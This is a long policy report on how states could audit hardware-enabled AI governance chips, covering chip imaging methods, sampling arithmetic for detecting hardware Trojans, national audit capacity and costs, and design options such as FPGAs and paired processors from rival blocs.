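The team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the newest chip. Dust and debris affected 161 cells. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Puschner calls the results a cause for "cautious optimism". His colleague Steffen Becker says a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips would improve the results.

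The 517 false alarms are very few for 3.4 million cells, but only about one alarm in 15 was real, and somebody has to check each one. At five minutes apiece, checking the 360 false alarms on the 28 nm chip would take 30 hours, nearly as long as the microscopy took.

The detection software ran for only two to five hours per chip, while imaging the 28 nm chip under the microscope took about 37 hours per square millimetre for one layer. Better AI might catch the changes that Puschner and colleagues missed and save people from checking so many false alarms, but it would do little to shorten the imaging. At the same rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of Nvidia's H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, and the H100's smaller features would require finer and therefore slower imaging. A guarantee processor of 5 square millimetres, for example,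 would take about eight days per layer.

Auditors can speed this up by spending more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that modern chips have up to 100 layers and suggests working on many layers at once, by stripping each of several copies of the chip down to a different layer. Auditors could also scan several sampled chips in parallel, or use microscopes with many beams. Scanning only the security component is the cheapest way to save time. Spreading the layers over many copies works well if all the copies are identical, but for sampling purposes, 100 chips with one layer examined on each do not count as 100 fully examined chips.

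### What researchers have learned since

Published research lags behind the chips in AI data centres. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that reported the smallest chip generation studied. Most covered chips between 180 and 28 nm, which entered production between 1999 and 2010. Only four covered 22 nm or below, and none covered the newest type of transistor, which factories began making around 2022. Government laboratories may be well ahead of the published work, but a state without one cannot find out how far.

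Much of the published work is also hard to build on. The 187 papers came with 30 sets of tools and data. Karadağ and colleagues tried all 30 and could reproduce the key results for seven.

More recent work uses deep learning to read the images. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) describes SEM2GDS, a system that converts microscope images directly into layout files. Models trained on one chip tend to do badly on another because materials, shapes and image quality vary. For legal reasons, laboratories seldom share images. Federated learning might help, because each laboratory trains the model on its own images and shares only the changes to the model.

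Another line of research tries to design chip layouts that leave a saboteur no room to add malicious circuits, known as Trojans. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totaling 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7 nm process, and three experts tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses, so although careful layout may make sabotage harder, somebody still has to examine the manufactured chips.

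### X-ray and infrared methods

With an inspection method that left the chip working, auditors could check every chip they bought. X-rays and infrared light are candidates because both pass through silicon.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Equipment | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and electron microscope | A few nanometres | 23 to 53 hours for 1 to 2 mm² of one layer | Multi-million-dollar laboratory | No |
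| Laboratory X-ray | 75 to 80 nm | Just over 10 hours for 1,200 cubic micrometres | Modified electron microscope with an X-ray detector | No, technicians thin it first |
| Synchrotron X-ray | 4 nm | 40 hours for roughly 130 cubic micrometres | Building-sized particle accelerator | In principle |
| Infrared photography | Roughly a micrometre | Short | Camera and infrared lamps | Yes |

The laboratory figures come from the US standards agency NIST. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) describe making a three-dimensional image of part of a 130 nm chip. Imaging the same region with the previous detector had taken about 240 hours. They think the new detector could have produced a comparable image in less than two hours.

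The region's volume and depth imply an area of only about 360 square micrometres. Imaging a full square millimetre would take a little over three years at the 10-hour rate, or seven or eight months at the two-hour rate. The team also had to grind the chip down until only 3.3 micrometres of circuitry remained, so it could never have worked again. Commercial X-ray machines typically resolve 300 nm to 1 micrometre, according to Fonseca and colleagues. That is too coarse to show individual transistors on any recent chip.

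Synchrotrons, particle accelerators that produce extremely bright X-rays, do far better. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that Tomas Aidukas and colleagues, at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, reached a record resolution of 4 nm on a commercial 7 nm chip, which is much closer to today's AI chips than anything in the Puschner trial. An upgrade to the accelerator could in theory cut the 40 hours of data collection to one. Even then, imaging a square millimetre of circuitry as deep as NIST's would take about three years, compared with more than a century at the 2024 speed.

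In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, the Swiss team of Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025) write that such X-ray methods lack the throughput to inspect microchips on a large scale. They hope to speed up imaging by exploiting the regular, flat layers in which factories build chips. For now, X-rays are better suited to re-examining a suspicious spot than to searching the whole chip.

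Infrared imaging, by contrast, is cheap and does not damage the chip. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a way to photograph the silicon inside a packaged chip, using infrared light that passes through its back. *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips* notes that the method lacks the resolution to examine individual cells, but it can show whether the large blocks of the circuit are the right size and in the right place. That would help auditors catch a substitute chip in a genuine package, and they could check every guarantee processor this way before the factory closes the secure enclosure.

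### How many chips to destroy

Close examination destroys a chip, so auditors can examine only a sample and must calculate how likely it is to include a compromised chip. Suppose that *n* chips are compromised and that the auditors pick each chip independently with probability *p*. The sample misses any one compromised chip with probability 1 − *p* and all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so it includes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

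Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling one device in 1,000. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the auditors have a 63% chance of sampling at least one. Aarne and Petrie also say that the most expensive steps, such as thorough imaging, could be limited to some of the sampled chips. But if the auditors image only one in ten of the sampled chips, the chance of imaging at least one compromised chip falls to about 10%.

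Imaging can also miss a compromised chip. If it recognises one with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. The table gives the share of chips that auditors must destroy for a 95% chance of detection, first with perfect imaging (*d* = 1) and then with *d* = 0.5.

| Compromised chips | Share to destroy, perfect imaging | Share to destroy, imaging that works half the time |
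|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 10 | 26% | 52% |
| 1 | 95% | Not achievable |

Puschner and colleagues found half of the replaced cells at 28 nm. That rate may understate the chance of detecting a Trojan on a whole chip, because a Trojan made of several altered cells gives the examiners several chances to notice it. If they had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of three cells, they would notice at least one 87.5% of the time.

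The formula is too optimistic in another respect. It treats each examination as an independent chance of detection, but the compromised chips probably all carry the same alteration. If the microscope can't show it on the first chip, it won't show it on the fiftieth. A state that thinks there is a 20% chance its method can't detect the alteration it fears cannot raise its chance of detection above 80% by destroying more chips.

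### Small fleets

Auditors have to destroy a much smaller share of a large buyer's fleet than of a small buyer's. If 1% of the chips are compromised and imaging is perfect, a 95% chance of finding at least one compromised chip requires destroying about 278 chips from a fleet of 2,000, or 14%, but only about 299 from a fleet of one million, or 0.03%. The two samples are similar in size because each chip drawn has roughly a 1% chance of being compromised in either fleet.

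At an illustrative $30,000 a chip, the small state loses about $8 million of a $60 million purchase, while the large buyer loses $9 million of a $30 billion one. The small state would have to order about 2,280 chips to end up with 2,000 working ones. The auditors would have to destroy 155 chips in a fleet of 200 with two bad chips.

A smaller fleet doesn't reduce the laboratory work either. Imaging just one layer of 299 guarantee processors, each 5 square millimetres, would take a microscope like Puschner's more than six years, or ten such microscopes about eight months. A small state could save money on the chips by sampling bare guarantee processors before assembly, but this would save no microscope time and would reveal nothing about what happens during assembly.

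It could also accept less certainty and destroy fewer chips. Destroying 68 of its 2,000 chips would give it a 50% chance of finding at least one of the 20 chips with a Trojan, and destroying 20 would give it an 18% chance. Those odds are poor for a state that wants to know what it has bought, but they might deter a supplier with customers all over the world, which would lose far more from one proven Trojan than it could gain from spying on a single small buyer. An intelligence agency that had infiltrated the factory without the supplier's knowledge would have less to lose.

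If states instead all rely on one sample from the whole production run, a small state is protected only if nobody can steer particular chips towards it. Suppose that a factory ships a million chips and that the 20 compromised ones all go to one small state. A sample of 299 from the full million would have about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. Aarne and Petrie want each customer to receive as random a selection of devices as possible, so that an attacker can't predict where a bad batch will end up. If the factory distributed the million chips at random, a state that bought 2,000 of them would most likely receive none of the 20 compromised ones.

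### How many chips the attacker needs

Checking a sample of chips can't prove that the whole fleet matches the design. If auditors examine 299 chips and all of them match, they can be 95% confident, assuming perfect imaging, that fewer than 1% of the fleet's chips differ from the design. A fleet of a million could still contain almost 10,000 that differ. Whether that is acceptable depends on what someone could do with that many.

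A limit on training takes more chips to evade than any other rule, but even there, 10,000 bad chips might be enough for a substantial run. If the same fleet contained 1,000 bad chips, auditors would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one. If it contained only ten, which might be enough to break a rule on deployment or fine-tuning, they would have to destroy about 259,000.

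To find a single device that could let a powerful model out, auditors would have to destroy 95% of the fleet. Protecting against such a device therefore requires measures that cover every chip, such as oversight inside the factory or nondestructive testing.

A hidden function is much easier to find if it is in every chip. If someone has added an off-switch to the masks, the stencils the factory uses to print all its chips, any chip in the fleet contains it. The auditors need only a few chips, to allow for dust and spoiled layers, and a state can spare those even from a small fleet. The state should take them from its own delivery, in case the supplier makes a special version for one customer.

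For a state with little money, this is probably the physical check most worth paying for. It addresses a buyer's fear of surveillance or remote shutdown, and it takes perhaps five chips instead of 278. It is much less useful for making sure that a neighbour isn't evading a training limit, because the neighbour may have tampered with only some of its chips.

### Deciding which chips deserve the most scrutiny

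Nobody could afford to examine every kind of chip in a data centre this closely, so Ilhan and colleagues, the Oxford team who surveyed ways of verifying chip manufacture, propose tiers of assurance. The chips for which a successful attack would do the most damage would get the most demanding checks, combining several techniques. Because chipmakers are secretive about their factories, the team also suggests using neutral third parties as verifiers and sharing data in ways that don't expose trade secrets.

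In a flexHEG, the guarantee processor would clearly belong in the top tier. The AI chip next to it is harder to place because it could contain a hidden off-switch of its own but is far too large to image in full with the equipment Puschner used. The sampling arithmetic suggests that the tiers should depend on how many chips an attacker needs as well as on damage.

The United States has begun to define its own tiers. According to the chip-security company Rambus, the National Security Agency published best practices on 25 August 2026 for the first of three planned levels of assurance for custom chips, along with a catalogue of threats. Other states may find the levels useful as a checklist, though those that remember Dual_EC_DRBG will want their own experts to review them first. There is no common scale yet. In January 2026 NIST held a workshop on hardware security for industry, universities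 and government. *Workshop on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware Into Standards*, the report by Rekhi, Goren and Guo, includes a call for unified trust models based on evidence. Until there is a common scale, a state that receives a certificate that its chips have passed inspection should ask how many chips the inspectors destroyed, who chose them, and which layers the inspectors examined.

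## Which states and firms can do each part of the audit

There is no complete flexHEG to audit yet, so the best guide to who could audit one is past work on similar hardware. Many states have engineers who can review firmware. Few have a laboratory that can work out a circuit's design from a physical chip, and fewer have a leading-edge chip factory within their borders.

Circuit extraction, which recovers the netlist from a chip, is the hardest capacity to map because governments and their contractors publish little about their work. Most of the public research comes from universities. Karadağ and colleagues work at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, and they cite work by groups at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, the University of Florida and the German chipmaker Infineon. The Canadian company TechInsights takes chips apart commercially.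 The US defence department has its own chip agency, the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA). HigherGov's summary of the agency's budget, *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support*, lists hardware assurance and analysis among DMEA's capabilities.

| Task | Who has done it, or something close | How good the public evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware review | Britain's Huawei centre, NCC Group, Anthropic | Good for finding bugs, poor for ruling out backdoors |
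| Design review | Graz University of Technology, lowRISC, Google, NCC Group | Good for parts of two open roots of trust |
| Formal proof | Anthropic, Theorem, Runtime Verification, the Australian team behind seL4 | Good for software, thin for complete chips |
| Circuit extraction | The university groups above, Infineon, TechInsights, probably DMEA | Fair for 28 nm and older, thin for newer chips |
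| Advanced imaging | Paul Scherrer Institute (Switzerland), NIST (US) | Demonstrations on tiny regions |
| Factory access | Taiwan, South Korea, the US and China, which host TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC | Clear on who owns the factories, thin on whether outsiders could inspect them |
| Key management | Nvidia and other chip designers, states that run electronic identity cards | Very thin for AI chips |

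An organisation in the table may have done the task only once, on a much simpler chip, and may be unwilling to work for a foreign government.

An *auditing state* can do all or most of the hardware checks itself, while a *relying state* must accept someone else's findings for most of the audit. In practice, the difference is one of degree. Karadağ and colleagues point out that a government agency can't verify its contractors' results when their tools and data are proprietary, so it has to trust them. Defence work is also less likely to give others the means to check it. Among the papers they reviewed, 10% of those with defence funding or affiliations came with public tools or data, compared with 19% of those with neither defence nor industry ties.

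### People, equipment, access and legal standing

A state that can't do one of these tasks may lack people, equipment, access to designs and factories, or the legal standing to demand that access. Publishing the design gives the state access to the design but not to the factories, and it doesn't provide the people, equipment or legal standing.

Hardware reverse engineers are scarce because few people learn the skill. Software reverse engineering has hobbyists and plenty of commercial demand, but Karadağ and colleagues find less of both for hardware, so public research and teaching are among the few ways to learn it. A state starting from nothing would probably need several years to build a competent team, even if AI takes over some of the code review.

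Equipment is easier to buy, but a state that buys only a standard electron microscope may be unable to detect the Trojans it is most worried about. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines Trojans that replace a logic cell with another that looks much the same in microscope images. Some imaging methods reveal differences in doping that ordinary images don't show, but according to the paper, uniformly good images of this kind across a whole chip would probably be costly and hard to get.

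Auditors need access to the chip's layout, sample devices, the factory and the maker's records of how it handles keys. For hardware already in data centres, Petrie and colleagues suggest that the designers could share documents and source code and justify their choices to experts from the other side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits at chip factories. It rates their feasibility as high and the time needed as under a year. Inspectors can start that quickly only if the factory's owner and its host government let them in.

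Legal standing means the right to demand documents and samples, to open chips, and to tell others what the auditors found. It can come from a contract, a treaty or domestic law. Britain obtained it by agreement with Huawei, which accepted the condition because it wanted to stay in the British market. A buyer of 2,000 AI chips has far less to offer Nvidia. The law can also hinder states that have everything else an audit requires. Karadağ and colleagues warn that even open-source tools for reverse engineering chips could count as dual-use technology under EU rules. A German laboratory might then need an export licence to give such a tool to a partner in Kenya.

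### Where the designs, tools and factories are

Most of the figures below come from the research group Epoch AI. Its *What you need to know about AI chips* covers the companies that design and make the chips, *AI Chip Components* covers the chips' parts, and *Geopolitics of AI* covers where the chips end up. The market researcher TrendForce provides the market shares for design software and for contract chipmakers, which make chips that other companies design. The contract chipmaker shares appear on DRAMeXchange and in Focus Taiwan.

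| Part of the industry | Who holds it | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia: about half of units, over 66% of computing capacity | Late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Chip design software | Synopsys 31%, Cadence 30%, Siemens 13% | 2024 | TrendForce |
| Contract chipmaking, all generations | TSMC 72%, Samsung 6.5%, SMIC 5.1% of revenue | Early 2026 | DRAMeXchange, Focus Taiwan |
| Leading-edge AI chip fabrication | TSMC: nearly all | 2026 | Epoch AI |
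| Advanced packaging for AI chips | TSMC: nearly all | Late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron: most of it | Late 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands): all | 2026 | Epoch AI |
| AI computing capacity, by location | US 72%, China about 10% | Since 2022 | Epoch AI |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory packaged beside an AI chip, and lithography machines print the circuit patterns on silicon. The need for both limits how easily a state could start making its own AI chips if it didn't trust the ones on offer, but doesn't determine who can audit a guarantee processor.

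Koopmanschap and Barten argue that there are so few factories, packaging plants and suppliers that inspectors could follow every new AI chip from production to data centre. The inspectors would need the consent of only a few governments, above all Taiwan's, but any of these could refuse. The list of firms and states involved may grow a little. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm chips on the market early in the year, ahead of TSMC. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, cites a Commerce Department estimate that the US share of leading-edge logic manufacturing will rise from zero in 2022 to 20% by 2030. By then the United States should have leading-edge factories it can inspect under its own law.

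Auditors also need design software to produce a netlist or check a layout. In 2025 the US restricted sales of this software to China, then lifted the restrictions within weeks as part of a trade deal, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Lifts Export Curbs on EDA Software to China* (2025). An auditing state that depends on foreign tools could quickly lose access to them.

Location determines which chips a state can physically reach. If the United States has 72% of AI computing capacity and China has 10%, all other countries together have about 18%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, which used to be strong in supercomputing, now play marginal roles. The US had 5,427 data centres of all kinds in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country (Euronews, 2026). Ownership is also concentrated, with five American companies holding an estimated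 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 (Epoch AI). A small state that wants evidence about other countries' compliance will therefore mostly be asking about chips located in the United States and owned by American companies.

### How states have built capacity

The United States has worked on trusted chips for longer than most countries. According to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025), the deputy defence secretary Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy in 2003, and the Pentagon and the National Security Agency set up the Trusted Foundry programme the next year. The Pentagon's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits factories and other suppliers, which must protect military chip designs under secrecy or arms-export rules.

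The programme struggled to keep up with the industry. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), by a working group from the American defence industry and government, recounts that for ten years IBM was the only member that offered anything more advanced than 90 nm. IBM then sold its chip business to GlobalFoundries, and the Pentagon had to negotiate to keep access through a US subsidiary. By 2017 the programme could offer nothing more advanced than 32 nm chips, while commercial factories were already making 14 nm chips. Its security rules also excluded most foreign factories.

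The Pentagon was too small a customer to change this. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* explains that advanced chipmakers need huge volumes to recover their investment, while the military wants small batches of specialised chips. According to 2022 slides on the NDIA website, weapons systems made up about 1% of American chip demand. If the US military can't get a leading-edge factory to adapt to its security rules, a state that buys a few thousand AI chips is very unlikely to do so through purchasing power alone.

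Washington has since spent much more and changed its approach. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Microelectronics Technology Development and Support* (2014) shows $33 million for the Trusted Foundry in fiscal year 2013 and $35 million in 2014. A later programme, described in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Trusted and Assured Microelectronics* (2017), combined the foundry work with supplier accreditation and a federation of defence laboratories that check hardware and software. The Pentagon requested $512.2 million for it for fiscal year 2026, according to HigherGov's *Trusted & Assured Microelectronics*. I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* also describes a deal for securely made chips. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* cites a congressional committee that preferred measurable checks on commercially made chips to dedicated trusted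 factories. Such checks are closer to what an auditor of governance hardware would do.

Governments can also withdraw funding. GAO (2026) found that the Commerce Department had cancelled most of its chip research and development efforts because they did not fit the administration's priorities, but had continued its subsidies for factories.

Germany has put its effort into research. Its cybersecurity innovation agency, the Cyberagentur, commissioned the study by Sisejkovic and colleagues as part of a project on trustworthy IT and published it in July 2023. The study sets out a research agenda for the following 10 to 15 years and mentions a research ministry programme on trustworthy microelectronics that ran from 2021 to 2024. The German Research Foundation also helps fund the Bochum group. As a result, Germany has some of the best public expertise in chip inspection, though it has no leading-edge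 chip factory.

Much of this work protects a country's own designs from somebody else's factory. Sisejkovic and colleagues explicitly treat the chip's designer as trusted and do not consider a customer who distrusts the designer. The Trusted Foundry programme also guards American designs. A state that buys foreign governance hardware has the opposite problem, because the designer is the party it most wants to check. It can use the same microscopes and many of the same skills, but that does not give it a right to the foreign designer's files.

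China has concentrated on making its own chips. Epoch AI reports that about 6% of the AI chips sold in 2025 were Huawei's, which come from a separate manufacturing chain. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. China can inspect the factories in that chain whenever it likes, but it would still have to audit any American chips it imports. Little public information exists about how well it could do that. The best survey of the field, by Karadağ and colleagues, covered only papers in English, so it could easily have missed Chinese work.

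National AI security institutes would need different staff and laboratories to inspect chips as auditors, because governments set them up to test AI models. The American institute does belong to NIST, which also has the X-ray equipment.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's new *Hardware AI Governance Lab* brings together chip architects and policy researchers, and plans to release its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026. Its affiliates include James Petrie, Aytunç Ilhan and Naci Cankaya, who helped write much of the literature on flexHEGs, verifiable chip manufacture and devices that record a data centre's traffic. The team is strong, but the field is so small that a state seeking reviewers with no connection to the people who proposed these designs would have few to choose from.

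### A ladder of audit capacity

A state can use the following ladder to see where it stands and what the next step would cost. The costs are rough estimates for auditing one design of guarantee processor. They assume $200,000 a year for each employee, including overheads, and yearly laboratory upkeep at a tenth of the purchase price. Each rung's staff numbers and yearly costs include those of the rungs below, but its set-up cost is on top of theirs.

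| Rung | What the state can do | Staff | Set-up cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check signatures | Confirm who signed the firmware and which version devices report | 1–2 | Negligible | $0.2–0.4 million |
| 2. Rebuild firmware | Compile the published source and compare it with the supplier's binary | 3–5 | Under $0.1 million | $0.6–1 million |
| 3. Test devices | Fuzz devices, trigger their tamper responses, photograph bare chips in infrared | 6–10 | $0.5–1 million | $1.2–2 million |
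| 4. Review and prove | Read the design and source, rerun proofs, follow every update | 20–45 | $1–2 million | $4–9 million |
| 5. Open older chips | Delayer chips of 28 nm or older and compare them with the layout | 30–60 | $5–20 million | $7–14 million |
| 6. Open leading-edge chips | Do the same for the newest chips, in useful numbers | 60–120 | $50–200 million | $18–46 million |

Britain's Huawei centre, with its 39 staff, is a guide to the upper end of the estimate for rung 4. The estimate for rung 6 is the least certain, partly because nobody has publicly shown a complete inspection of a leading-edge chip. Ten microscopes at several million dollars each would cost tens of millions, and the state would also need to buy the tools to prepare the chips.

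The practical requirements rise most between rung 4 and rung 5. Up to rung 4, the state mostly needs published files, a few devices and good engineers. On rung 5 it also needs a layout from the supplier and people who can strip a chip without ruining it. At the speed of the Bochum trial, fully examining a guarantee processor of 5 square millimetres with ten layers would take one microscope about 77 days, so a laboratory with a single microscope could examine four or five a year. That would be enough to look for an off-switch in the masks, but not to sample a large fleet.

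The ladder doesn't include factory inspections or oversight of signing keys because a state can't get them with money alone. A state on rung 2 might use a treaty to get an inspector into a factory in Taiwan that a state on rung 6 may have no right to enter.

### Japan and Estonia on the ladder

Japan has more of what an audit needs than most middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists Japan's strengths in materials, sensors and precision engineering. Japanese companies such as JEOL and Hitachi make electron microscopes, so equipment should not be an obstacle, and Japan could recruit from its large chip industry. Reaching rung 5 within a few years looks realistic, and rung 6 is at least worth attempting. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests that middle powers might specialise in one part of the AI supply chain. Chip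 inspection could be a good speciality for Japan.

Japan's weak points are access and legal standing. Brookings describes Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI models for robots and industry. The project plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips, so it remains exposed to American jurisdiction. If those chips came with guarantee processors, they would cost $825 million at an illustrative $30,000 each, and rung 5 would add roughly 1 to 2% of that a year. Destroying a sample of about 300 chips would cost another $9 million. Japan could afford all this, but it would still need Nvidia to hand over a layout. It has some bargaining power because American chip companies depend on Japanese materials and equipment. Brookings advises against using that dependence as a threat, because that would invite a confrontation.

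Estonia, with fewer than 1.5 million people, has run a digital state for two decades but has no comparable chip industry. In 2017 it learned that about 750,000 of its identity cards contained an Infineon chip that generated weak keys. The chip's software had passed a formal security certification, but researchers led from Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found the flaw. Estonia's engineers moved the cards to a different type of key, which most holders could install online, and suspended the certificates on cards that still had the old keys. Estonia could do this because it ran the card system itself. With AI chips, it would probably have to wait for the designer to sign a fix.

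If Estonia bought 2,000 AI chips at the same illustrative price, for a total of $60 million, it could reach rung 3 for 2 to 3% of that a year. Rung 5 would cost 12 to 23% a year, and a small country would find it hard to keep 30 or more specialists busy between deliveries. Estonia should probably stop at rung 3, with a few people who can read the most sensitive parts of the source code. Its first hires should be engineers who can rebuild the firmware, because if their binary doesn't match the supplier's, Estonia can publish the steps for anyone to repeat.

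## Choosing designs that need less auditing

The cost of an audit depends on the hardware's design as well as on the auditors. Before hiring auditors, a state can ask for hardware with fewer parts to check, or for an arrangement that doesn't require it to trust the parts it can't check. Some of these options are open to any buyer, but others need rival powers or a large chip company to cooperate.

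### A small, separate processor

Building governance functions into the AI chip itself would give them the most direct access to its computations. But auditors would then have to trace those functions through a huge proprietary chip whose designers often have to choose between security and speed. In the 18 expert interviews for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the security experts often favoured a separate region of the chip that handles only security. Leading AI chips such as Nvidia's didn't have one.

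The flexHEG goes further and puts these functions in a separate guarantee processor, which can be slow because it only spot-checks the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to double-check the work of one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. That is about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and they think less might be enough. In the version that uses a network card, up to 800 gigabits of data pass through a buffer each second, and the processor reads only a small fraction of the data.

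More factories can also make a slow processor. If it is made at 40 nm, equipment like the Bochum team's should be good enough to inspect it. But the same circuit takes up more area when made with older technology, and larger areas take longer to image. A state should therefore ask for no more computing power than the rules require.

Engineers can also add a separate processor to existing AI chips. Petrie and Aarne think this could take two to four years if it goes smoothly. They estimate that chips with built-in governance functions would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

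However, an attacker can cut off a separate processor more easily. If it sits in a spare slot on the circuit board, it depends on other components for an accurate copy of the AI chip's memory, and a sophisticated attacker might falsify that copy. A network card is harder to bypass because the chip needs it to communicate with other machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a root of trust could be a decoy, a sound component with no real connection to the rest of the chip, so auditors have to check the wiring too. A dedicated security chip can also be insecure. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's that had a high security certification.

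### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, leaves the factory as a grid of largely identical logic blocks. The owner then loads a configuration file that sets what each block does and how the blocks connect. Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee processor's logic on an FPGA, partly because anyone can audit a published configuration.

They also think the uniform structure might make physical inspection easier. Auditors may be able to compare the blocks with one another, which would help a state whose supplier won't hand over the layout. Comparing them could expose a change to a few blocks, but not one that the maker made to the master design and copied into all of them.

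An FPGA also makes sabotage harder to plan. A saboteur in the factory doesn't know which block will later check signatures, and the state can rearrange the logic after delivery without changing what it does.

The main drawback of FPGAs is their inefficiency. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose of the University of Toronto estimated in 2007 that basic logic takes about 35 times as much area on an FPGA as on a dedicated chip and runs three to four times slower. Microscope images of an FPGA may be easier to interpret, but auditors have to image far more silicon.

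Some parts of an FPGA aren't uniform, including the circuitry that loads the configuration. In 2020 researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy showed that attackers could read and alter encrypted configurations on a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs. The flaw was in the silicon, so owners could remove it only by replacing the chips. FPGAs also reintroduce Thompson's compiler problem, because the maker's software usually produces the configuration file. A state should ask for an FPGA with open tools, or at least tools its own engineers can use to reproduce the file.

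### Processors from rival blocs

Aarne and Petrie propose a design for states that can't agree on a single trusted processor. Two blocs each design and make a guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. If the outputs differ, the device locks down. A backdoor in one processor is of little use unless the other has a matching one. They also describe a version with three processors that decides by majority vote. Engineers already use similar arrangements to catch faults in safety-critical computers.

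| Arrangement | One corrupt processor tries to approve a forbidden training run | One corrupt processor tries to stop the AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Two, outputs must match | Fails, and the device locks | Succeeds |
| Three, majority decides | Fails | Fails |

Requiring two processors from different makers to agree protects well against evasion but makes sabotage easier, since either maker could stop the chip by causing a disagreement. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this risk. For a state that mainly fears a foreign off-switch, two processors could be worse than one. Adding a third would solve that problem only if its maker were independent of both blocs, because any two compromised processors could outvote the sound one.

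In an example from Aarne and Petrie, a second processor raises the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might accept 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level support. For Estonia's illustrative order of 2,000 chips, the extra 5% would be a one-time cost of $3 million, while a laboratory able to open older chips would cost $7–14 million a year.

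The design reduces auditing because a state outside both blocs would not have to inspect either processor. Aarne and Petrie argue that such a state only has to trust the blocs not to collude. They also say the design works best with few blocs, ideally two, whose members trust one another.

Cryptography needs random numbers, but the processors can't each choose their own because they have to produce identical outputs. Cankaya and colleagues use a coin-flip protocol to deal with a similar problem in their network device. In a typical coin-flip protocol, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two, so neither side can steer the result.

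Comparing outputs can't reveal a flaw in the shared specification, and honest teams can make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported in 1986 that 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance. A corrupt processor could also leak data through something that nobody compares, such as the timing of its signals.

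Everyone still has to trust the circuit that compares the outputs, and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, with a different bloc designing and producing each. An attacker would have to get through both, but more layers would probably make the chip harder to cool and repair.

### An enclosure made by the other side

Aarne and Petrie also propose that rival blocs design and make the enclosures for each other's AI chips. Each bloc then has a strong reason to make an enclosure that the other can't open undetected. This removes much of the need to audit for deliberate weaknesses that would help the chips' owner, and it avoids the cost of two enclosures per chip.

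The owner may still worry that the maker has left itself a secret way into the casing. But exploiting a weakness in a casing usually requires physical access, and the owner can keep the maker's staff out of its data centre.

The same exchange would probably fail for the guarantee processor, which acts on licences and updates from outside. Aarne and Petrie point out that bloc A could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict bloc B's chips in unexpected ways. Keeping bloc A's engineers out of the building would not prevent this.

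An enclosure that can disable the chip poses some of the same danger, because its maker could hide a timer in the trigger. The exchange is safer with an enclosure that only reveals tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough for verification, and estimate that adapting existing methods to AI data centres would take two to ten person-years. They note that people have reportedly broken some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to tamper secretly with a large share of a data centre's chips.

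### Network taps and power sensors

A verifier can avoid trusting the AI chip by using its own devices to measure it from outside. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes network taps, which copy data travelling between machines, and analogue sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power use. The verifier can buy these from suppliers it trusts and attach them to chips already in use.

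The data centre's owner then has to worry that the devices are spying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using simple, open designs that are the same for all parties, physically scanning the devices, dismantling a random sample, and strictly limiting what they can transmit. A relying state that hosts foreign inspectors would have to do this checking, but a power sensor with no internet connection is much easier to examine than an AI chip.

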